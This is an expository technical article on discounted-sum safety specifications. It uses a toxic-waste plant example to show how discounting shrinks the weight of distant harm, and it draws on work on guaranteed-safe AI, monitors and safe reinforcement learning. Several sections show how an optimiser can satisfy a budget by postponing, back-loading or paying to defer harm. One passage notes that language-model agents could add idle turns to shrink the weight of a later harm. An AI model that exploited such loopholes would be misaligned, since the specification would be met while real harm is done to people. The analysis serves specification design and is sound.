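# Discounted-sum specifications and the weight they give to distant harm

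## What is a discounted-sum specification?

A discounted-sum specification is a mathematical requirement that limits the total cost of a system's behaviour over time, with later costs counting for less. It multiplies the cost of each step by a factor that shrinks with every step into the future, and requires the sum to stay under a limit. Such sums are common in economics, in reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and reward) and in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as it should.

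The vocabulary comes from the study of systems that move in steps. One example is a chemical plant where a computer controls the waste handling. At each step the plant is in some *state*, which records whatever matters for what happens next, such as how full the tanks are and which valves are open. The controller picks an *action*, the plant moves to a new state, and the step incurs a *cost*, a number that may stand for money, damage or injury. A *run* is one complete sequence of states and actions, possibly infinite. The controller's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. Often an action fixes only the probabilities of the next state, because a pump, for example, may fail one time in a thousand. A model with such actions, probabilities and costs is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the system becomes a *Markov chain*, which moves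 from state to state by chance alone.

A *specification* formally defines which behaviour is acceptable, and a *verifier* is a procedure that determines whether a given system meets it. *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (de Alfaro, 2003) describes a specification in classical verification as a set of runs. The verifier checks whether every run the system can produce belongs to the set, and the answer is yes or no. With a discounted-sum specification, the answer is also yes or no, but the verifier computes a number first.

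### The sum and the budget

Write c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on for the costs at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ for the *discount factor*, a fixed number between 0 and 1. The *discounted sum* of the run is

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

so that a cost at step t enters with weight γ to the power t. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) give the same formula (with λ for the factor; other authors write α or β) and call the discounted sum central to reinforcement learning. The count starts at 0, which means that a cost incurred at once keeps its full weight.

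Suppose γ is 0.9 and a run costs 3 at step 0, nothing at step 1, 10 at step 2 and nothing after that. The plain total is 13, and the discounted sum is 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.1. If the same costs come in the opposite order (10, 0, 3), the plain total is still 13, but the discounted sum rises to 10 + 0.81 × 3 = 12.43. A specification limits the discounted sum to a *budget*. With a budget of 12, the first run complies and the second does not, although they differ only in the order of their costs.

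If no single cost exceeds C, the discounted sum over an infinite run is at most C + γC + γ²C + …, a geometric series that equals C/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, this bound is 100C. A plain sum has no such bound, since a cost of 1 at every step adds up to infinity. The factor 1/(1−γ) is called the *effective horizon* because it roughly measures how many steps ahead still count.

### On every run, or on average?

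When outcomes depend on chance, a policy has many possible runs, each with its own discounted sum. The requirement "the discounted sum must stay at or below 10" is then incomplete, because the limit could apply to every possible run or only to the expected value, the average of the sums over all runs weighted by their probabilities.

These demands can differ widely, as in a small game that de Alfaro uses for another purpose. Two players each choose a bit, 0 or 1. If the bits match, the game moves to a goal state and stays there; if they differ, the players try again. A first player who chooses at random has a one-half chance of matching in each round, whatever the opponent does, and so reaches the goal with probability 1. It is still possible, though, that the bits never match. Suppose each step that begins without a match has a cost of 1, and γ = 0.99. The probability that the players are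 still trying at step t is one half to the power t, so the expected discounted sum is 1/(1 − 0.99/2), or about 1.98. On the run that never matches, the sum is 100. The random policy therefore meets a budget of 10 in expectation but fails it on the every-run reading, because of a run that has probability zero.

The every-run reading is stricter, because if no run goes over budget, the average cannot either. It follows classical verification, where a single bad run is enough for a system to fail. Expectation is the usual choice in work on MDPs, but its weakness for safety is that it gives the same value to a policy that costs 5 on every run and a policy that costs nothing on 99 runs in 100 and 500 on the hundredth. As Bertrand and colleagues point out, the expected value is a poor guide to how the sums are distributed. They study a quantity between the two readings, the probability that the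 discounted sum exceeds a given threshold, and show how to approximate it as closely as desired for a finite Markov chain. A specification could cap that probability instead, though most of the literature on discounted costs uses one of the two main readings.

### Where discounting came from

Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied games that two players play over a series of states. In each state, both players choose a move, and the moves determine a payment and the probabilities of the next state. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes that Shapley required play to end with probability 1. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes on his paper, shows how this condition bounds the expected total payment. Let s be the smallest probability of stopping at any step and M the largest possible payment. The chance that play survives a step is at most 1−s, so the expected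 total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + …, which equals M/s. This is the geometric series from above with 1−s in place of γ. A game that stops with probability 0.01 at each step weights its payments just as a discount factor of 0.99 does.

In that setting, a payment due at step 1,000 counts for little because the game will almost certainly end before anyone makes it. The same formula also works when play goes on forever and γ only expresses that later payments matter less. Attia and Oliu-Barton, in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Shapley with proving that competitive stochastic games have a discounted value, meaning a definite amount that each side can secure when payments are discounted. An MDP is the special case in which only one player has choices to make.

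Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the same decade. The method splits a long decision problem into the current choice and the problem that remains after it. A constant discount factor suits this method well because the discounted sum of a run equals its first cost plus γ times the discounted sum of the rest, counted from the next step. In the example with costs 3, 0 and 10, the rest of the run has the sum 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and 3 + 0.9 × 9 gives 11.1 again. An algorithm can therefore assign each state the best discounted sum obtainable from it, and compute these sums from one another without tracing whole runs.

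By the end of the twentieth century, discounting was standard in economics, game theory and the study of MDPs. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) describes the common intuition that the far-away future is less important than the near one. Verification had little use for that intuition, since a yes-or-no property takes no account of when a violation occurs. In *Discounting the future in systems theory* (2003), de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar proposed applying discounting to systems that run forever, on the grounds that a potential bug in the far future is "less troubling" than a potential bug today. They defined discounted versions of the standard properties of infinite runs and gave algorithms to check them. The discounted versions are also robust to small changes in the system, and their values can be computed to any precision.

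De Alfaro's companion paper of the same year explains the objection to yes-or-no properties. If a system must never leave a set of safe states, one that leaves the set once, after an expected time far longer than its own expected lifetime, fails just as one that leaves it on the second step does. De Alfaro instead gives a run the score 1 − γᵏ if it first leaves the safe set at step k. With γ = 0.99, a first violation at step 10 gives a score of about 0.096, and one at step 1,000 gives about 0.99996, where 1 is perfect. If the first violation carries a penalty of 1 and every other step a penalty of 0, the discounted sum of penalties is γᵏ, so the score is 1 minus that sum.

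Discounting is reasonable for a machine with a limited working life, because a failure that would come after the machine is scrapped does no damage. It is less obviously reasonable for damage that outlasts the machine.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Proposals to base the safety of AI systems on proof have made what a specification counts more important. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems in critical uses need a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components together. A *world model* describes mathematically what the system's actions would cause, and may give a set of probability distributions when the right one is unknown. A *safety specification* assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of policy and world model. A *verifier* computes or bounds that number, ideally with a proof that outsiders can check, and the system qualifies if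 the result falls in a permitted range. Such a proof covers only the specified quantity. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, citing Goodhart's law, that a proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for the proxy. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to remain reliable.

Discounted sums fit this framework, which allows bounded reward functions as specifications but excludes unbounded ones because it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely. A discounted sum of costs up to C never exceeds C/(1−γ), so dividing its expected value by that bound gives a number from 0 to 1, as the definition requires.

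Dalrymple and colleagues use a finite time horizon. In one illustration, the specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that probability is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and about 37 per cent over 1,000. This formula lowers confidence in the proof as the number of steps grows, whereas discounting lowers the weight of later harms. A harm at step 1,000 still counts in full. They also suggest deploying a system for a finite period, since a shorter period leaves less to verify. When the period ends, the system must pass verification again, shut down or switch to a safe mode.

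However, limiting how long a system operates does not determine how long its consequences count. A controller that shuts down at step 100 may have filled a tank that leaks at step 1,000. Under the framework, the world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, so the specification determines which effects are relevant and until when.

The British research agency ARIA has funded a programme along these lines since 2024, and its planning documents describe specifications mainly in terms of probability. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) wanted a "gatekeeper" AI to prove, for instance, an upper bound on the probability that a system's actions have significantly unsafe consequences. In *Safeguarded AI*, v2.0 (May 2026), Ammann moves the programme away from the gatekeeper plan and towards tools for verification in general. Her example of a specification is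 an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. She also expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and their surrounding assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so people must audit these carefully. A bound on the probability of harm is incomplete without a period, because "at most one in a million" means something different over the next year, the next century and all time. A discount factor is one way to fill that gap.

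### The waste example

Suppose the plant controller from the beginning of this section holds a batch of toxic waste at step 0. It can treat the waste at a cost of 5, after which the batch causes no further cost, or store it at no immediate cost. If it stores the waste, the tank corrodes and leaks at step 1,000, causing damage worth 1,000. The state records how long the waste has been in the tank, so the model includes the leak and when it happens. The discount factor is 0.99 and the budget is 10.

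| Policy | Real cost | When it falls | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Discounted sum | Within the budget of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 5 | step 0 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| Store | 1,000 | step 1,000 | about 0.000043 | about 0.043 | yes |

Chance plays no part here, so each policy has exactly one run, and the every-run and expectation readings agree. A verifier would correctly certify both policies. Storing is even the better policy by the specified measure, because its discounted cost is less than a hundredth that of treating, although the damage it does is 200 times as large as the cost of treatment. If the budget of 10 applied to the undiscounted sum, treatment would meet it and storage would exceed it.

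## How little does a harm count when it is far away?

At γ = 0.99, the leak in the waste example shrinks from 1,000 to about 0.043. Other discount factors give very different figures. The table shows the weight γᵗ for four of them, along with the effective horizon and the *half-life*, the number of steps it takes the weight to halve (ln 2 divided by −ln γ).

| γ | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight at step 100 | Weight at step 1,000 | Weight at step 10,000 |
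|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.000027 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.000043 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Each nine added to γ lengthens the time scale about tenfold. At γ = 0.9999, the leak would add 905 to the sum, and storage would exceed the budget of 10 many times over. At γ = 0.99, no realistic damage figure is large enough for a harm at step 10,000 to noticeably affect the sum. If the costs counted deaths, the death of all eight billion people at that step would add about 2 × 10⁻³⁴.

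Costs beyond the effective horizon still count towards the discounted sum. A cost exactly at the horizon has a weight of roughly 0.37, and if every step costs the same, about 37 per cent of the sum comes from beyond the horizon. At ten times that distance, the weight is about 0.00004.

### When the rest of a run stops mattering

Let c be the largest cost that a single step can incur. At worst, every step from n onwards costs c, and together these steps add

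γⁿc + γⁿ⁺¹c + γⁿ⁺²c + … = γⁿ · c/(1−γ).

This is the *tail bound*. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) uses it, with c = 1, to bound the error from cutting off an endless game after a fixed number of steps.

The bound also gives a point after which a verdict can no longer change. Call the unused part of the budget the *slack*, s. Once the tail bound is no larger than the slack, the run complies whatever happens later. That is the case from the first step n at which

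γⁿ ≤ s(1−γ)/c, or equivalently n ≥ ln(c/(s(1−γ))) / (−ln γ).

In the waste example, c is 1,000 and the budget is 10. A plant that stores its waste has no costs before the leak, so its slack stays at 10 and the right-hand side of the first inequality is 10 × 0.01/1,000 = 0.0001. Since 0.99^n first falls below that at n = 917, the verdict is final 83 steps before the tank leaks. Even a leak that cost 1,000 at every step from 917 on would leave the discounted sum under 10.

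A larger possible harm delays the cut-off surprisingly little. If the harm in the worst step could reach a million, the cut-off would come at step 1,604. A simpler formula by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, restated in *The many faces of optimism* (2008), shows why. The cut-off never comes later than the effective horizon times ln(c/(s(1−γ))), which is about 921 steps for the plant. The size of the harm enters only through a logarithm, so a harm a thousand times larger adds about seven effective horizons.

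When a run exceeds its budget, this can also be detected in finite time. If costs are never negative, this follows because later costs cannot reduce the sum. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) proves that, for bounded weights of either sign, any run whose discounted sum exceeds the threshold has a finite beginning whose every continuation also exceeds the threshold.

Runs whose sums are very close to the budget are harder to judge. In *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) study monitors, which are programs that watch a system as it runs and report whether a discounted sum lies in a target range. They prove that no fixed waiting time is long enough for exact verdicts, because some run will always be so close to the limit that the remaining tail determines whether the sum is in range. A fixed time is enough if the monitor is allowed to be wrong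 when the true sum is within a tolerance ε of the limit. The monitor can then stop once the tail bound has shrunk to 2ε. With ε = 0.5 and step costs from 0 to 1,000, their formula gives 1,145 steps after step 0 for the plant, and they show that no monitor with the same tolerance can guarantee a verdict sooner.

### How long is a step?

These figures are all in steps, and a step may last a millisecond or a year. The effective horizon in real time is the length of a step divided by 1−γ. For a humanoid robot that receives 50 commands a second, *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) puts it at about 0.1 seconds for γ = 0.8 and about 1 second for γ = 0.98.

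OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 used a longer horizon. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a step of 0.133 seconds and a γ of 0.9993, which give a horizon of about 180 seconds. When the researchers resumed training with longer horizons, the program won more often, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes). With the 180-second horizon, the end of a 45-minute game has a weight below one millionth at the first move. But the program discounts from the current step each time it chooses a move, so the end of the game eventually comes within its horizon. A budget that counts from step 0 would give the end of the game that same tiny weight throughout.

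Suppose the plant controller acts once an hour, which puts the leak about six weeks away. Engineers then upgrade the controller to act every six minutes and leave γ at 0.99. The horizon drops from 100 hours to 10, and the same leak now falls on step 10,000. Its new weight is the old weight raised to the tenth power, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, even though the tank and the damage are the same as before.

To keep the old horizon, the engineers must increase γ from 0.99 to its tenth root, about 0.999. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives the general rule, γ = e^(−λh) for steps of length h and a constant λ, by requiring that a given extra delay always shrink the weight by the same proportion, however much time has already passed. A common approximation sets γ to 1 minus the step length divided by the desired horizon. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues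 (2026) used this approximation to train controllers for a simulated rocket engine at several action rates, and training went better than with a single fixed γ. The values of γ in *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) also fit this approximation: 0.99 for steps of 50 milliseconds, 0.998 for 10 and 0.9996 for 2.

Ongoing harm must also be scaled to the length of the time step, though a one-off harm such as a leak should not be. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) rescales the discount factor "to prevent unfair shortsightedness" and, in its full scheme, also multiplies each step's reward by the step's length. Likewise, a plant that does 1 unit of damage an hour should incur 0.1 per six-minute step, because counting 1 unit at every step would make the hourly total ten times too high.

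In *ProCredit* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, a step is one round of the agent's interaction with its task, called a turn, rather than a length of time. Each extra turn that leaves the situation unchanged cuts the value of all later rewards by a fraction 1−γ, or 5 per cent at γ = 0.95. Agents trained this way used fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard tasks. Idle turns also reduce the weight of a later harm, so a policy can improve its score by adding them before the harm occurs. Such discounting is unusual for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for them set γ to 1, which is possible because every response ends and the sum stays finite.

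### How large must a penalty be?

A designer who wants to keep γ could instead increase the penalty for harm. A penalty at step t has to be 1/γᵗ times as large as an immediate one to count the same, and at γ = 0.99 and t = 1,000 that factor is about 23,000. For storage to look as bad as treatment, which costs 5, the specification would have to set the leak's penalty at roughly 116,000, though the real damage is 1,000.

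Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty must be to keep a reward-seeking system away from harm altogether. In their setting, an engineer marks certain states as violations. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car moving so fast and so close to a pedestrian that braking no longer helps. An action is unsafe if it leads to either kind of state. After a violation, the system stays in that state and receives a penalty of C at every later step.

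The lemma assumes that the system is deterministic and that a violation follows an unsafe action within H steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, it states that an optimal policy always prefers a safe action to an unsafe one if

C > 1/γᴴ − 1.

The proof compares the best that an unsafe action can bring with the worst that a safe one can. After an unsafe action, the system can collect at most a reward of 1 at each of the steps 0 to H−1, and from step H on it pays C forever. Its discounted total is at most

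(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) − C(γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + …) = (1 − γᴴ − Cγᴴ)/(1−γ).

After a safe action, the system can avoid violations forever while earning at least 0 per step, so its total is at least 0. The safe action is certain to have the higher total if 1 − γᴴ − Cγᴴ is negative, which rearranges to C > 1/γᴴ − 1. (Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state, which the system enters one step after the action, so their H should strictly be one larger here.) For rewards between any r_min and r_max, the same steps give C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

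No penalty C below the bound works in every case. If the unsafe path gives a reward of 1 at each step until the violation and the safe path gives none, any such C leaves the unsafe path with the higher discounted sum.

At γ = 0.99, the required penalty is about 0.1 for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 23,000 for H = 1,000. Because the penalty applies at every step after the violation, the last figure equals a single penalty of about 2.3 million at the moment of harm, in a problem where the best possible total reward is 100. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) independently analysed such single penalties. It found that a finite penalty always suffices if failure comes within a bounded time, but that the required penalty grows in proportion to 1/γᵀ, where T is the longest possible time to failure. For rewards between 0 and 1 and T = 1,000, its formula also gives up to about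 2.3 million.

Raising the penalty preserves the guarantee, but Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make a learning system explore poorly and make the numerical problem badly behaved. Thomas and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their experiments, where larger values of C led to fewer violations but slower learning of the task.

The result is weaker still in random systems. Thomas and colleagues sketch a version for these systems in an appendix. They call an action unacceptable if it leads to harm with probability at least p even under the best later choices, and they let q be the least probability that this harm comes within H steps. Their condition requires C to exceed a fraction with denominator qγᴴ − p. But they also note that q cannot be larger than p, so the denominator is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive C satisfies their original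 inequality. The argument would need a clear gap between the risk of acceptable actions and the risk of unacceptable ones.

The most important assumption is that H, the limit on how many steps a violation can take to arrive, is known. This suited the experiments, which used simulated robots whose violations were mostly falls, with γ = 0.99 and predictions 10 steps ahead. A robot that has lost its balance soon falls, and a car's stopping time limits how early a driver must brake. Corroding tanks have no such limit, and without one no finite penalty is enough. By the lemma, a penalty of C covers only violations that arrive within ln(1+C)/(−ln γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 covers 687 steps and a penalty of a million covers 1,374.

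*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) still relies on the assumption. Xue, Yuan and colleagues train systems on records that contain few or no accidents, and need to recognise states from which an accident is inevitable. They assume that the accident follows within a fixed number of steps, and their proof that the method flags all such states holds only "for large enough γ". How large γ must be depends on how states are scored. If safe states score −1 and unsafe ones +1, their lower bound for a state t steps from harm is 2γᵗ − 1, even with a perfect model of the system. A positive score marks a state from which an accident is inevitable, so the bound guarantees a warning only within one half-life of the accident, which is 68 steps at γ = 0.99.

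The proposed remedy is to shorten the delay before the penalty by having a language model write a stricter cost function, which also counts states close to the unsafe ones as unsafe. In the waste plant, the penalty would then apply as soon as a tank began to corrode, but someone would have to know beforehand that corroding tanks leak.

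## When does postponing harm make a policy compliant?

A discount factor gives later harm less weight by design. Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, describe discounting as a preference for good outcomes sooner and bad outcomes later. For a specification, it matters how long harm must be postponed before a non-compliant policy becomes compliant. The figures below use γ = 0.99 unless otherwise stated.

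A single harm of size H at step t adds γᵗH to the discounted sum. If the run has no other costs, it stays within a budget B when

γᵗH ≤ B, or equivalently t ≥ ln(H/B) / (−ln γ).

For the leak in the waste example (H = 1,000) and a budget of 10, the right-hand side is 458.2, so any policy that delays the leak until step 459 or later complies. From step 528 on, the leak's discounted cost is also lower than the cost of 5 for treating the waste at step 0. A leak with a harm of 1,000,000 is within the budget if it happens at step 1,146 or later.

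If the specification limits the expected sum, a policy can comply by delaying harm instead of preventing it. Delaying an inevitable leak by 459 steps lowers the expected discounted damage about as much as making the leak a hundred times less likely.

Sometimes a policy can comply only by postponing harm. Suppose the plant holds three batches of waste at step 0 and must decide then whether to treat or store each one. Treating all three costs 15, which exceeds the budget of 10. Treating two and storing the third costs 10.04, which is still over budget, so every compliant policy stores at least two batches. The budget allows only two treated batches but 231 stored ones, whose leaks would do damage worth 231,000.

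### Paying to keep a harm away

Operators can often hold a harm off for a fee, for instance by patching a tank or cooling its contents. Suppose damage worth H happens now unless the plant pays p, and the plant faces the same choice again at every later step. Paying once and suffering the damage one step later costs p + γH. That is less than H exactly when

p < (1−γ)H,

which is 10 for damage worth 1,000. At the next step the comparison is the same, so a plant that gains from paying once gains from paying again. If it pays for n steps and then suffers the damage, the discounted sum is

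p(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) + γⁿH.

The discounted sum is a weighted average of p/(1−γ), the discounted total of paying the fee forever, and H, the damage if it happens immediately. Each further payment shifts weight from H to p/(1−γ). If the fee is below 10, every payment lowers the sum, and paying forever gives the lowest sum.

At a fee of 9, for example, paying forever has a discounted cost of 900, compared with 1,000 for the damage. But the plant's total undiscounted payments exceed 1,000 after 112 steps and keep growing without limit. If it ever stops paying, it suffers the damage as well.

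The plant can meet the budget of 10 only if the fee is lower, at most 0.1 per step. With a fee of 0.05, it can also stop after 527 payments and let the tank leak, because the discounted sum is still only 9.98. The undiscounted total is about 26 in fees plus 1,000 in damage.

Paying indefinitely can be reasonable, as with a dam that needs maintenance for as long as it stands. It becomes a problem when a lasting remedy exists and discounting makes a recurring fee look cheaper. Treating the waste costs 5 once. Paying a fee of 0.04 per step instead has a discounted cost of 4, so it ranks as the cheaper option, even though the actual payments reach 5 after 125 steps and the waste is still there.

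### A task that never gets finished

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of such a perpetual cost. A system has six states, numbered 0 to 5. It starts in state 0, and its goal is state 5. At each step it moves one state up or down, except that a move down from state 0 leaves it there. A step taken in state x has a cost of x + 1, and costs end when the system reaches the goal.

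Without discounting, going straight to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying in state 0 costs 1 per step forever, an infinite total. With discount factor γ, going to the goal costs 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴ and staying costs 1/(1−γ).

| γ | Discounted cost of reaching the goal | Discounted cost of staying in state 0 | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.43 | 10 | stays for ever |
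| 0.95 | 13.11 | 20 | reaches the goal |
| 0.99 | 14.60 | 100 | reaches the goal |

The switch occurs at about γ = 0.916. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy even turns back from state 1, where the penalty is 11 for retreating and 11.59 for finishing. From state 2, it continues to the goal.

Georgiev and colleagues also prove more generally that whenever a system can reach its goal but can also cycle, some combination of costs and discount factor makes an optimal discounted policy never reach the goal. They grant that a careful choice of γ can prevent this, but a value that is safe for one task may fail for a longer one. If the chain has 15 costly steps instead of five, with costs rising from 1 to 15, finishing costs 109.3 at γ = 0.99 and staying costs 100. The optimal policy stays in state 0 again, although the undiscounted cost of finishing is only 120.

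Georgiev and colleagues call discounting for robots "a large and dangerous deviation from truecost", where "truecost" is their word for costs that correspond to physical quantities or money. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) likewise recommends setting the discount factor γ to 1 when counting norm violations in problems of finite length, so that distant but inevitable violations are not "artificially devalued".

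A system can postpone harm without intending to. The six-state system stays put because 10 is less than 11.43. Any optimiser that gains from storing waste will store it if it searches the possible policies well enough to find that one. This is true even of optimisers that don't minimise cost. A controller that maximises the plant's output within the budget also gains from storage, because treating a batch uses half of the budget and storing it uses less than half of one per cent.

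*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another simulated planner that procrastinated, this time under hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall quickly at first and more slowly later. The mechanism differs because a hyperbolic discounter may plan to act soon and then drop the plan when the time comes. With a constant γ, the optimal plan is to store from the start, and it does not change.

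### Harms that grow or persist

Real harms often get worse while they wait: contamination spreads, and corrosion weakens more of the tank. Suppose a harm grows by a fraction g at every step. If it comes at step t, it adds ((1+g)γ)ᵗH to the discounted sum. Waiting lowers this amount as long as (1+g)γ is less than 1, which means

g < 1/γ − 1,

or about 1.01 per cent per step. In other words, postponement pays if the harm takes longer to double than its weight takes to halve, which is 69 steps.

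If a harm of 1,000 grows by 0.5 per cent for each step it is postponed, its discounted value fits the budget of 10 from step 910 on. By then the harm has grown to about 93,600, so the specification permits a harm about 94 times as large as the one it rules out at step 0.

When harm grows faster than the threshold, discounting correctly discourages delay. If an infection doubles every three days and a step lasts a day, each day of delay increases the discounted damage. But the growth per step depends on how long a step is. In a plant with hourly steps, contamination that spreads by 5 per cent an hour is well above the threshold. If engineers shorten the step to six minutes and leave γ at 0.99, the same contamination grows by 0.49 per cent per step, and postponing it reduces the discounted damage.

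Some harms also continue after they begin. Dohmen and Trivedi study rewards that lose value after someone receives them, as a used car does on a dealer's lot. If a share δ of the value survives each step, they show that the discounted sum with depreciation equals the ordinary discounted sum multiplied by 1/(1−γδ). The same algebra applies to lingering damage. If a spill begins at step t, does damage h in that step, and then does a share δ of the previous step's damage in each later step, it adds γᵗh/(1−γδ) to the discounted sum.

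For damage that never fades, δ is 1. A spill that does 10 units of damage at every step for ever therefore counts the same as a single leak that does 1,000 units at the step when the spill starts. If the spill starts at step 459 or later, it fits the budget of 10, although its total undiscounted damage is infinite. Even a spill that gets worse has a finite discounted sum, as long as its damage grows by less than 1.01 per cent per step.

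### Saving the danger for later

Safety requirements in practice often limit how frequently something dangerous may happen. A training method that works with discounted sums needs that limit as a discounted budget. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, describe one conversion. They give each dangerous step a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, and assume that the dangerous steps occur uniformly over the run. If the permitted rate is r and the run has N steps, the budget is

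r(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ), or roughly r/(1−γ) for long runs.

A limit of 10 per cent becomes a budget of 0.1/0.01 = 10.

The conversion works reasonably well when danger is spread evenly over time. A policy that is dangerous at every tenth step has a discounted sum of 10.46 if the first dangerous step is step 0, and 9.55 if it is step 9. The true rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so the discounted budget is only slightly off.

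It fails badly for a policy that saves its danger for later. Suppose a policy is safe at steps 0 to 229 and dangerous at every step from 230 on. Its discounted sum is

γ²³⁰/(1−γ) = 100 × 0.0991 = 9.91,

so it passes. In a run of 1,000 steps, 770 of them are dangerous, or 77 per cent. Over an endless run the rate approaches 100 per cent. Meanwhile, a policy that is dangerous at the first 11 steps and safe ever after has a sum of 10.47 and fails, with a rate of 1.1 per cent over 1,000 steps.

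The experiments of Ma and colleagues show no sign that the robots postponed harm. They trained simulated robots to collect bonuses among obstacles, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and also measured the undiscounted share of dangerous steps. With their method, this share averaged about 6 per cent in both tasks, below the 10 per cent limit. A robot has little chance to postpone collisions when obstacles are scattered over an arena. There is far more opportunity to postpone harm in a plant with ageing tanks, so the assumption that danger is spread evenly over time would need separate evidence there.

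### Does it help to check again at every step?

One reply is that a system can be judged again after step 0. The leak has a tiny weight at step 0, but a check at step 900 would give it a large weight because the leak is closer by then. Whether this works depends on which budget the later check uses.

One option is to carry the old budget forward. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do this to keep a system within its budget on every run, apart from runs with probability zero. They add the remaining budget z to the state, so that the policy can take it into account. After a step with cost c, the new remaining budget is

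(z − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ re-expresses the budget from the standpoint of the next step, so an unspent budget grows by about 1.01 per cent per step. A budget of 10 passes 1,000 after 459 steps without costs, which is the delay that makes the leak compliant. By step 1,000 it has grown to about 231,600, far more than the leak costs. A check against the carried budget correctly applies the original requirement, which permits the leak, so it never flags the stored waste.

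The other option is to reset the budget to 10 at every check. At step t, the discounted cost of the coming leak is then 1,000 × γ^(1,000−t). This first exceeds 10 at step 542, so the alarm comes 458 steps before the leak.

A fresh budget can be looser than the original one as well as stricter. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example that Haviv published in 1996. It limits a long-run average instead of a discounted sum. The system may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states. With probability one half, the system enters a region where it will spend 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a point where it can choose between an option that pays $20 per step, with 10 per cent of its time in bad states, and a safer option that pays $10. Choosing the $20 option breaks the limit when measured from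 the start, because the average of 20 and 10 per cent is 15 per cent. A fresh check at the point of choice would allow it. To respect the original limit, the system would have to stay at or below 5 per cent from that point on.

For the stored waste, a fresh budget is the stricter choice, but an alarm at step 542 helps only if someone can still act on it. Suppose the waste can be treated only until some last step, after which it hardens in the tank. Treatment still costs 5 whenever it happens.

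| Last step at which treatment works | What a controller that minimises discounted cost does at that step | Does the fresh check give an alarm in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 472 or earlier | lets the tank leak | no |
| 473 to 541 | treats the waste | no |
| 542 to 999 | treats the waste | yes |

If the last opportunity comes at step 473 or later, a controller that minimises discounted cost treats the waste even without an alarm, because by then the leak weighs more than 5. The alarm matters for a controller that maximises output within the budget and would otherwise keep storing the waste. In the first row, neither the controller's calculation nor the check prevents the leak.

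Ma and colleagues call a state infeasible if no policy can keep the discounted sum from that state within the limit. When a car is too close to an obstacle to brake in time, the crash follows within seconds, so discounting barely changes which states count as infeasible. When harm is slow, a state can still count as feasible long after the harm has become unavoidable. If treatment stops working after step 300, the leak is unavoidable from step 301, but the plant's state still counts as feasible through step 541, so every check passes for those 241 steps.

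### Checking the whole future in advance

A verifier can avoid the late alarm by applying all the fresh checks before the system starts. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) defines a requirement of this kind. A policy satisfies it only if, after every history the policy can produce, the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run is within a limit set for the current state. One motivation for the requirement is to address back-loading, where low early costs offset high later ones under the usual constraint.

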